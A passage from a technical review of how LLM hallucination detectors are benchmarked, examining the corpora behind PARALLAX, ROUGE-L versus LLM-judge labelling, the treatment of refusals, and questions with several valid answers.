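DRIFT's fall to 0.62 is harder to interpret. It shows that 0.96 was a poor guide to the probe's performance on a model's own answers, but switching to live answers changes more than their wording. The model's own errors may be subtler than ChatGPT's invented ones, and marking the new answers can introduce mistakes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not specify how they marked them, how many there were or whether they retrained the probe. They also do not report testing the control on the live answers, where a fall would have been better evidence that wording caused the drop.

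### Who wrote the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers that an LLM judge labelled. According to Ravi and colleagues, who built it, its roughly 15,000 items come from three sources:

- Four question-answering datasets about finance, reading comprehension, COVID-19 and medical research provide 1,000 items each. Half of these have the dataset's own correct answer. For the other half, which use different questions, GPT-4o changed the correct answer subtly to make it wrong.
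- HaluEval provides 10,000 question-answering items.
- RAGTruth provides 900 items, of which 160 contain hallucinations.

The labels for the first source follow from its construction, and annotators who checked 200 items agreed with 94 percent of the labels. Ravi and colleagues trained an LLM judge, Lynx, but they used HaluBench to test it.

About two-thirds of HaluBench thus comes from HaluEval, a corpus that Hussain and Kantarcioglu put in the opposite group and disregard in their conclusions.

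RAGTruth contains real model errors. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages or data and asked them to answer questions, summarise news or describe businesses. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama 2. Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of each of the 17,790 responses, and they agreed on whether there were any for 91.8 percent of the responses. None of the six models is among the twelve in *PARALLAX*.

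All six corpora therefore use supplied answers. A further sign of this for HaluBench is the score of 0.97 achieved there by one of the 22 detectors, which compares hidden states just before and just after the answer. *PARALLAX* describes this detector as requiring the teacher-forced format. The corpora still differ in whether the prompt shows one answer or two. For HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu seem to have made that choice themselves, since the standard test by Li, Cheng and colleagues shows a model one answer, chosen at random from the true and the false one.

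### Whether sampling detectors had a fair test

HaluBench does not give each question both a true and a false answer, so the proof about complete pairs does not apply directly. But Ravi and colleagues chose at random which questions from the four datasets would get an altered answer, so the question contains no information about the label. The same is true of the HaluEval items if they follow the random choice in Li, Cheng and colleagues' own test. A detector that uses only the prompt therefore has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on almost all of HaluBench, so INSIDE's score of 0.50 would be expected even if the method worked perfectly.

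INSIDE's scores may also be explained by the sampling temperature. *PARALLAX* states in its appendix that all generation used a temperature of 0, at which a model normally gives the same answer every time. With ten identical samples, INSIDE would give every item the same score and get an AUROC of exactly 0.50, as it did on four of the six corpora. But activation variance also needs samples that differ, and that method scored 0.82 on HaluBench, so the setting can't have applied to every run.

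SelfCheckGPT, unlike INSIDE, checks a given answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not specify which answer it checked when it scored 0.54 on HaluBench. If it checked a new answer from the tested model, the label belonged to a different text, and a score near chance would be expected. If it checked the supplied answer, it failed at a task that a similar model handles fairly well. Ravi and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the passage, question and answer and asked it to reason about whether the passage supported the answer. It was right on 80.1 percent of HaluBench, and GPT-4o was right on 86.5 percent.

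These judges were not trained on the benchmark's labels, so detectors other than supervised probes can also work on HaluBench. P(True) also uses a model to assess an answer, but it scored only 0.60 in *PARALLAX*. The difference may come from the written reasoning or from what the prompt contained.

RAGTruth puts sampling detectors at a different disadvantage. The samples in *PARALLAX* came from Llama-3.3-70B, so disagreement among them measures that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 made an error. A question-only score could still carry some information about the label, since some passages may be hard for every model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusion that models give high probability to their own wrong words has the same problem, because it relies on log-probabilities of words that came from other writers.

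Niu and colleagues ran a fairer test of SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth, drawing three extra responses from the same model that wrote the response being judged. SelfCheckGPT reached an F1 score of 58.8, compared with about 52 for flagging every response. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain hallucinations with the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. On question answering, 35.0 percent of the responses SelfCheckGPT flagged contained hallucinations, compared with about 18 percent of all responses, if the 900 RAGTruth items in HaluBench are the question-answering part of the test set, as their number suggests. Its flags were therefore somewhat informative but far from reliable. A Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's labels did much better, with an F1 score of 78.7.

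*PARALLAX* is therefore not good evidence that sampling detectors fail on answers the tested model wrote itself. The format may explain why only supervised probes appeared to work, since they were the detectors that had both the supplied answer and the benchmark's labels.

### SAPLMA's two scores on HaluEval

Aiersilan's probe was nearly perfect on HaluEval, but a similar probe, the version of SAPLMA in *PARALLAX*, scored only 0.54 there. Both probes are linear and use the last token, and both experiments compressed the models to four bits.

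Training set size and layer choice are unlikely to explain the difference in results. Aiersilan trained on about 280 items, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400. Aiersilan's scores changed smoothly from layer to layer, so they would not drop to chance at a slightly higher layer.

HaluEval's items are also not too difficult for the probe, because SAPLMA scored 0.91 on HaluBench. If the 500 HaluBench items in *PARALLAX* had the same mix as the full benchmark, about 45 percent of the comparisons behind that AUROC were between two HaluEval items. If the probe had scored 0.54 on those and perfectly on all the others, its overall AUROC would have been 0.45 × 0.54 + 0.55 = 0.79. It must have done much better than 0.54 on the HaluEval items in HaluBench, unless the sample contained unusually few of them.

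This points to the way Hussain and Kantarcioglu presented HaluEval. Aiersilan gave the model one answer at a time, so the last token belonged to the answer being judged. In *PARALLAX*, a prompt with both answers might end in the same words whichever answer the label referred to, which would leave a last-token probe little to use. DRIFT averages over all the tokens of the response, which could be why it reached 0.96 on the same corpus. *PARALLAX* does not print the prompts, which would settle the question.

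### Transfer between corpora

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each corpus and tested it on all six. Rows give the training corpus and columns the test corpus.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
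| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

They read the table as showing that probes transfer well within a group of corpora but not between groups. Their example is the 0.725 for transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench, but they place those two corpora in different groups. The 14 transfers within a group average 0.50, and so do the 16 between groups. The better explanation for the 0.725 is that HaluBench consists mostly of HaluEval items, some of which may have appeared in both training and test.

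The table does support the simpler conclusion that a probe trained on one of these corpora is usually useless on another. Three scores on HaluBench are between 0.307 and 0.346, well below the score of about 0.5 expected from a probe that had learned nothing relevant. These probes probably picked up a feature that goes with falsehood in one corpus and with truth in the other. Stylistic features could easily behave this way.

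Even this conclusion needs some caution, because the probe in this table scored 0.640 when trained and tested on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 for the probe in the main results. Several other figures in *PARALLAX* also conflict.

| Result | Main results | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.910 in the verification table, 0.640 in the transfer table |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.890 in the verification table, 0.401 in the transfer table |
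| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.804 in the transfer table |
| Perturbation probe on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.970 in the verification table |
| Perturbation probe on TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.710 in the ablation table |
| Highest score on RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.57 in the text |

The perturbation probe, another method from the same paper, learns from deliberately corrupted answers. Some of the conflicting scores affect the conclusions. On MedHallu, DRIFT would be 0.18 above the text-only control if its score is 0.890, but 0.16 below if its score is 0.55.

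Activation variance scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, which contradicts the statement that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The same detector scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low score to models being confident about popular myths, so that low variance signals an error on that benchmark. This explanation doesn't work because the detector is a trained probe, and training would have taught it the direction of the relationship.

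### Writer and task as cues in RAGTruth

Other work contradicts the claim that RAGTruth is close to impossible for detectors based on hidden states. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fed RAGTruth's passages, questions and responses to four models that had not written the responses. They averaged each model's hidden states over the response at a middle layer, reduced the average to 512 numbers and fitted a logistic regression. The probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. The paper also lists earlier results on RAGTruth, including 0.803 for SAPLMA on responses from a single Llama model.

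Their probes were trained on 15,090 labelled responses, against 400 in *PARALLAX*, and had far fewer weights to fit than DRIFT. When they didn't limit a probe's flexibility, its AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own learning curves on RAGTruth were still unstable at 400 training items. The near-chance results in *PARALLAX* probably reflect too little training data for a probe of DRIFT's size, not a limit on what hidden states contain.

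RAGTruth also leaks information about its labels. Its responses are real model outputs, but the models differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in about 14 percent of GPT-4's responses and 66 percent of Mistral's. The rate also varies by task, from about 30 percent of responses in two of the tasks to 69 percent in business descriptions. A detector that recognised the task and the model's style could therefore do well without checking any claims against the passage.

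A detector that ignored what each response says, and scored it only by how often the model that wrote it hallucinates on that task, would reach an AUROC of 0.84 on the full corpus. This figure comes from the counts that Niu and colleagues published. The table compares such scores with those of the probes, but the comparison is rough because the probes' scores come from the test set, where hallucinations are less common.

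| Responses | Author's hallucination rate only | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.85 | 0.861–0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.73 | 0.858–0.870 |
| Summaries | 0.78 | 0.770–0.838 |
| All three tasks together | 0.84 | 0.879–0.894 |

The probes clearly do more than recognise authors on question answering, but author recognition alone could explain most of their performance on business descriptions and summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues found that leaving one author's responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a probe might still recognise an unfamiliar Llama model by its resemblance to the other two. Comparing responses by one author on one task would remove both author and task cues.

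Length is also a cue on question answering, where Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.712. It was no better than chance on the other two tasks. A text-only control that used only length would have detected a leak in one task and missed the differences between authors in all three.

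## Grading against one reference answer

The benchmarks in the last two sections came with answers and labels, but when the tested model writes its own answers, they still need to be labelled. Many studies do this by counting the words each answer shares with a single reference answer. Word-overlap labelling favours detectors whose scores rise with answer length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, two detectors that use hidden states ranked highest for one model with these labels. When an LLM judge supplied the labels, semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of a model's outputs, ranked highest instead.

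### How ROUGE-L marks an answer

ROUGE-L, first used to evaluate summaries, measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision P is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Under a common rule, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

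For example, the reference answer to "When was Pride and Prejudice written?" is "1813". A model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The only shared word is "1813", so recall is 1 and precision is 1/12. This gives an F1 of 2/13, or about 0.15, so the rule marks the correct answer wrong.

An n-word answer that contains the whole of a k-word reference scores 2k / (n + k). With a one-word reference, a correct answer fails the 0.3 threshold if it has more than five words. At a threshold of 0.5, which is also common, it fails if it has more than three.

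The rule can also pass a false answer. When asked how many episodes were in a television season, the model answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5.

Changing the threshold helps only a little. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers from three models by hand and found that the ROUGE-L threshold that best matched their labels was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the model. Even at the best thresholds, Cohen's kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Higher thresholds are still in use. For example, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) tests its detector with ROUGE-L labels and a threshold of 0.5.

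### The same detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 11,600 questions from three sets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer questions). Each model wrote one answer per question at a low temperature to be graded, and ten more at a temperature of 1 for the detectors to use. ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold produced one set of labels. GPT-4o-mini produced the other by comparing each answer with the reference and choosing "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse".

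Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The paper's text describes ROUGE's precision as high in places, but its results table gives 0.401. The counts below are reconstructed, and they reproduce the published precision, recall and agreement (which matches Cohen's kappa) to three decimal places.

| Labels | Wrong answers marked wrong | Right answers marked wrong | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
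|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the agreement of 0.142 probably understates how well ROUGE does on ordinary answers. But the two methods cannot have disagreed on all 200 answers. If they had, exactly one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.914.

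The two methods also differ on the full dataset, where ROUGE marked 7.8 percent of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0 percent. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors on small models, recommends checking a new set of labels against published accuracy figures, which could expose a discrepancy like this one.

The table shows how six detectors performed on Llama's NQ-Open answers. Effective rank (eRank) estimates the number of independent directions in which hidden states vary. LogDet measures the spread of the hidden states within one answer. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty across samples, adjusted for their length.

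| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | Rank | AUROC with judge labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.825 | 1 | 0.632 | 4 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 2 | 0.686 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 3 | 0.742 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 4 | 0.700 | 2 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 5 | 0.605 | 5 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 6 | 0.515 | 6 |

Kendall's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. A pair of detectors is concordant if the same detector ranks higher in both, and discordant otherwise. The correlation is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The six detectors here make 15 pairs, 10 concordant and 5 discordant, so the correlation is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. It would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

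All five discordant pairs are among the top four detectors, and the correlation within that group is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The choice of labels therefore nearly reverses the order of the detectors a reader is most likely to consider.

The paper's headline figure for established detectors is a 45.9 percent drop in AUROC, for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-based labels to 0.584 with judge-based labels, which is a 31 percent drop from the ROUGE-based score. The paper gets 45.9 percent by dividing the difference by the judge-based score instead.

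### How answer length affects both labels and scores

With ROUGE labels on NQ-Open, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.834 for Llama and 0.934 for Mistral, higher than any of the six detectors. With the judge's labels, its AUROC fell to 0.616 and 0.634. Length therefore helps detect real errors, but much less than it appears to under ROUGE.

Several detectors partly measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy's was weaker, at 0.44 and 0.63. For eRank, the connection may be partly mathematical, because the effective rank of a set of vectors cannot exceed the number of vectors. If the set has one vector per token, a longer answer can reach a higher score.

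This can make a useless detector look good. Suppose that a model gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, half of each group is long, and a detector scores long answers 1 and short ones 0. Its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that ROUGE marks every long answer wrong but marks the short ones accurately. The answers labelled correct are then all short, while two-thirds of those labelled wrong are long. An answer labelled wrong therefore scores higher than one labelled correct two-thirds of the time and ties with it otherwise, so the measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83.

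If length causes the reversal, shorter answers should reduce it. In a repeat of the experiment, the prompt included five examples of brief answers. ROUGE and the judge then marked similar shares of Llama's NQ-Open answers correct (28.1 and 29.2 percent), and the correlation between the two rankings of the six detectors rose from 0.33 to 0.73. For Mistral, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.33, but ROUGE still marked far fewer answers correct than the judge did (20.9 and 35.8 percent).

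The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding claims. With ROUGE labels, an AUROC of 0.852 on NQ-Open rose to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

None of the 108 AUROCs from the experiment without examples is below 0.5, even though 12 are within 0.02 of it. The study may therefore have reported each detector in whichever direction gave an AUROC above 0.5. The paper's rationale for eRank is that low values signal hallucination, but eRank rises with length and ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, so its high AUROC almost certainly comes from treating high values as the sign of hallucination. Similarly, perplexity tended to fall with length for Mistral, yet its AUROC reached 0.852 under ROUGE. Choosing the direction this way uses the labels, which an unsupervised detector would not have in practice.

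### When labelling errors change a ranking

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when labelling errors matter for a comparison of detectors. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are independent of a detector's scores once the truth is known, their formula simplifies to:

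observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71, and one of 0.70 as 0.64. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same as long as a + b exceeds 1. With enough data, independent errors therefore do not change which detector scores higher.

EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.816 with ROUGE labels and 0.686 with the judge's labels, even though ROUGE makes more errors than the judge. Independent errors would have lowered the AUROC, so they cannot explain the ROUGE results. AUROC can rise when the errors are related to the detector's scores. If a labelling method tends to mark correct answers as wrong when a detector also scores them highly, the detector gets credit for flagging correct answers. This effect differs in size between detectors, so it can change their ranking.

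Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four question sets, changing only how they graded the answers. They asked the models for a single complete sentence, which is longer than most reference answers. Answer length did well as a detector when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when an LLM judge assigned them.

Four people also marked each of 450 answers. ROUGE-L had a kappa of about 0.20 with the human labels at a threshold of 0.3, and 0 at a threshold of 0.5. The LLM judge had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as the agreement between two people. ROUGE-L's recall alone, which ignores extra words in an answer, had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.75. But a model could get full recall by listing several possible answers along with the right one.

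Probes trained on such labels pick up the bias. With the same kind of hidden state as input, a probe trained on ROUGE labels gave scores whose rank correlation with length was 0.7 in magnitude, compared with 0.0 for a probe trained on the judge's labels.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven detectors using human labels and a range of automated ones, with 100 answers for each combination of model and question set. Automated labels usually lowered the scores of the best detectors most. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, but an average of 0.81 with the more accurate automated labels. The formula predicts this pattern even for independent errors, because they move AUROC toward 0.5 and the drop is larger for detectors that start further above it.

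For Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy of the sampled answers was the worst detector with human labels, at 0.67, but with the least accurate automated labels it gained 0.29 on average and usually came first. Label errors unrelated to the entropy would not explain this gain, so the errors in those labels must have been related to it.

Ilia and Aziz also found that a labelling method's accuracy only roughly predicted whether it ranked detectors correctly. They recommend checking the ranking itself against one based on human labels. Of the 61 papers in their survey that used automated labels, only 14 had validated them against human judgements.

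### The judge's own errors

These results favour LLM judges over word overlap, but judges also make systematic errors. In the human study from *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge marked 24 correct answers wrong and only 3 wrong answers correct, according to the reconstructed counts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA. The model agreed with human labels on 95.3 percent of answers but marked 8.5 percent of the correct ones wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased.

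The judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. Valjakka and colleagues compared two prompts. The first defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support. The second required a contradiction or a specific false detail, and told the judge that true additions are acceptable. If the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first prompt but acceptable under the second if the added detail is true.

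With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinations, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With the second prompt, it marked 40 of them as hallucinations, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with both, at 0.69 and 0.71. But when Llama-3-8B judged the same answers with the second prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 that people had labelled wrong, compared with 43 under the first prompt.

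An LLM judge can therefore bring back the problem with long answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers and reused the first prompt, the share of correct answers that the judge marked wrong fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent. The prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* partly guards against this because one of its examples labels a full-sentence answer correct although the reference is only a name.

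Other shared causes of error may be harder to spot. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model is the judge and part of the detector, their errors could correlate, which would inflate the detector's AUROC. Researchers could also choose labels that suit their method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that picking a favourable marking method and settings could often raise a detector's AUROC substantially. Questions with several correct answers also cause problems for any marking method that uses a single reference.

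### Whether a refusal counts as a hallucination

An answer such as "I don't know" is neither correct nor a false claim about the subject, but a benchmark with two labels has to put it somewhere or leave it out. Word overlap will usually put it with the wrong answers, since it shares few words with the reference. With an LLM judge, researchers have to decide, and they have decided differently:

- *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations.
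- Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, put explicit abstentions in the same class as correct answers. Their work trains a detector on some models and tests it on others.
- Valjakka and colleagues label "I am not sure" as not a hallucination, and the judge's prompt in *CrossHallu* (2026) has the same rule for expressions of uncertainty.
- *OpenHalDet* drops abstentions from the scoring.

This choice can decide which detector scores better. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, two wrong ones and two refusals. It refuses consistently, so all ten samples for each refused question have the same meaning, and the first detector, semantic entropy, gives a score of 0. A second detector uses the model's self-assessment and scores each answer by 1 − P(True). It gives refusals high scores because the model assigns a low probability to "I don't know" being a true answer.

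| Answer | Semantic entropy | 1 − P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.8 |

Without the refusals, each detector wins three of the four comparisons between a wrong answer and a correct one. Counting refusals as hallucinations adds four comparisons. Self-assessment wins all four, while semantic entropy ties two and loses two, which earns it one point. If refusals count as correct instead, semantic entropy wins all four added comparisons and self-assessment loses them.

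| Treatment of refusals | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Counted as hallucinations | 4/8 = 0.50 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Counted as correct | 7/8 = 0.875 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The scores are invented, and real models may behave differently. For example, a model that refuses in some samples and guesses in others would have higher semantic entropy.

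How much this matters depends on how often the model refuses. The Llama results on NQ-Open that reversed the ranking included 139 refusals, about 7 percent of the answers in the hallucination class. Without them, semantic entropy's AUROC would be between 0.72 and 0.80 and eRank's between 0.61 and 0.68, whatever scores the refusals had received, so semantic entropy would still beat eRank. Its lead over EigenScore is less certain, because EigenScore's AUROC could be between 0.66 and 0.74.

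With five example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about 27 percent of the hallucination class. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.730 in that experiment. Depending on how semantic entropy scored the refusals, its AUROC on answers that were actually wrong could have been as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.

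## Questions with several valid answers, and errors a model repeats

A benchmark's choice of questions can favour one family of detectors even if its grading is perfect. Most test sets use questions with a single valid answer. If a model gives several different answers to such a question, at most one is right, so variation is usually a sign of ignorance. The amount of variation is no longer a good signal when a question has many right answers, or when a model makes the same mistake every time.

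Suppose a model responds to "Name a Nobel laureate in physics" ten times and correctly names ten different people. The semantic entropy is then ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If the same model says ten times that people use only 10 percent of their brains, the entropy is 0, the minimum. Semantic entropy would therefore rank the correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the misconception, and its AUROC would be 0 on a benchmark made up of these two kinds of items.

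### Missing knowledge, several valid answers and ambiguous questions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares detectors on matched versions of the same questions. The researchers started with 592 questions that had several valid answers, and GPT-5 drafted three versions of each. Human annotators accepted, edited or rejected every draft, which left 539 complete sets.

- **One valid answer.** A distinguishing clue makes only one of the original answers correct, so uncertainty should come from missing knowledge alone.
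- **Several valid answers.** The question asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Ambiguous input.** This version removes a key detail from the single-answer question, as in "When was that building constructed?" The model should ask for clarification, and any definite answer counts as wrong.

GPT-5 also graded the answers. It agreed with a human annotator on at least 98 percent of a sample of each type, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the results.

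The researchers tested 16 methods on five models. Five methods use token probabilities, five measure agreement among samples, five combine the two, and one asks the model to state its confidence. They did not test probes.

Their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers first. It is 0 if this works no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if the ordering is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the methods. The degree matrix method measures the average similarity of the samples.

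| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer plus ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

All 16 averages fell when questions had several valid answers, and the ranking changed too. Semantic density dropped from first place to eleventh, and stated confidence dropped from second place to last place. Semantic entropy rose from sixth to first only because its average fell less than those of the methods previously ranked above it.

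Token probabilities have the same weakness as sampling here. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each answer has probability 1/N, and the negative logarithm of that probability is ln N. With ten valid answers, this is again 2.30, although the model has made no mistake.

The averages hide large differences between models, as semantic entropy's AUROC shows.

| Model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer plus ambiguous |
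|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |

Having several valid answers made almost no difference for two of the smaller models. The researchers suggest that these models may have learned only one valid answer and keep repeating it, while larger models have learned several and vary between them. The drop for Llama-3.3-70B is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4.1's drop is only about 1.5 standard errors, and it gave only 28 wrong answers to single-answer questions and 44 to the others. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, where all five methods that need only text had a lower PRR on questions with several valid answers.

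Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5 percent of the time. They usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

The label for an ambiguous question depends almost entirely on the question. Gemma never asked for clarification, so all 539 of its ambiguous items counted as wrong, and another 167 single-answer items were also wrong. A detector that only recognised ambiguous wording would get an AUROC of (539 + 167/2) / 706 = 0.88 on this mixture, compared with 0.734 for semantic entropy. A probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognise the wording, so a high score would not show that it could tell true answers from false ones.

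### Why entropy works when there is one valid answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why entropy works well on single-answer questions. They measure a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution, which is zero when the two match. With one valid answer, this reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer.

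High entropy then guarantees a large error. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, the correct one gets only 0.1, and the error is 2.30. Low entropy does not guarantee a small error, because the model may be certain of a wrong answer. It makes a small error likely only if the model is rarely confident and wrong.

With several valid answers, even the first guarantee no longer holds. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. They estimate the true distribution from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which gives 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matched this distribution exactly would have an entropy of about 1.1 and no error. They prove that any distribution of model answers is compatible with both zero error and a large error, depending on the true distribution, so no function of the model's answer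 distribution alone can distinguish the two cases.

They then tested six models on TriviaQA and on MAQA and AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid answers. The table gives the range of a concordance score, which works like AUROC but uses the size of the error instead of a true-or-false label.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Small neural network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.91 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.69–0.80 |
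| MAQA | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |
| AmbigQA | 0.57–0.67 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.61–0.62 |

Semantic entropy beat the linear probe for five of the six models on TriviaQA but lost to it for all six on MAQA. The choice of questions therefore reversed the ranking, although neither method did well on MAQA. The probes were trained on labels marking the same errors they had to predict, but this gave them only a small advantage.

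These results are limited as evidence about false answers for two reasons. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered, so a probe that reads the answer might do better. The error measure also differs from correctness. A model that always answered "oxygen" would never be wrong about the fire triangle, but its error would be very large because it never mentions heat or fuel.

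### Treating ambiguity as a separate signal

A detector could also estimate whether a question is ambiguous and interpret its uncertainty score accordingly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. A third network estimates the probability â that a question is ambiguous. The final score is (1 − â) times the output of the network for unambiguous questions plus â times the output of the network for ambiguous ones.

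They tested this and a simpler method, which adjusts the error score according to ambiguity, with six uncertainty measures and five models. Ambiguity information raised PRR by more than 0.10 for some measures on standard datasets. Results improved even on TriviaQA, which is used as a single-answer benchmark although about 16 percent of its questions are ambiguous. The method needs labels for both errors and ambiguity, so the improved sampling detectors now require training data.

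Hidden states can help identify ambiguous questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, classifiers trained on hidden states detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for the uncertainty measures. On TriviaQA, the hidden states had no advantage.

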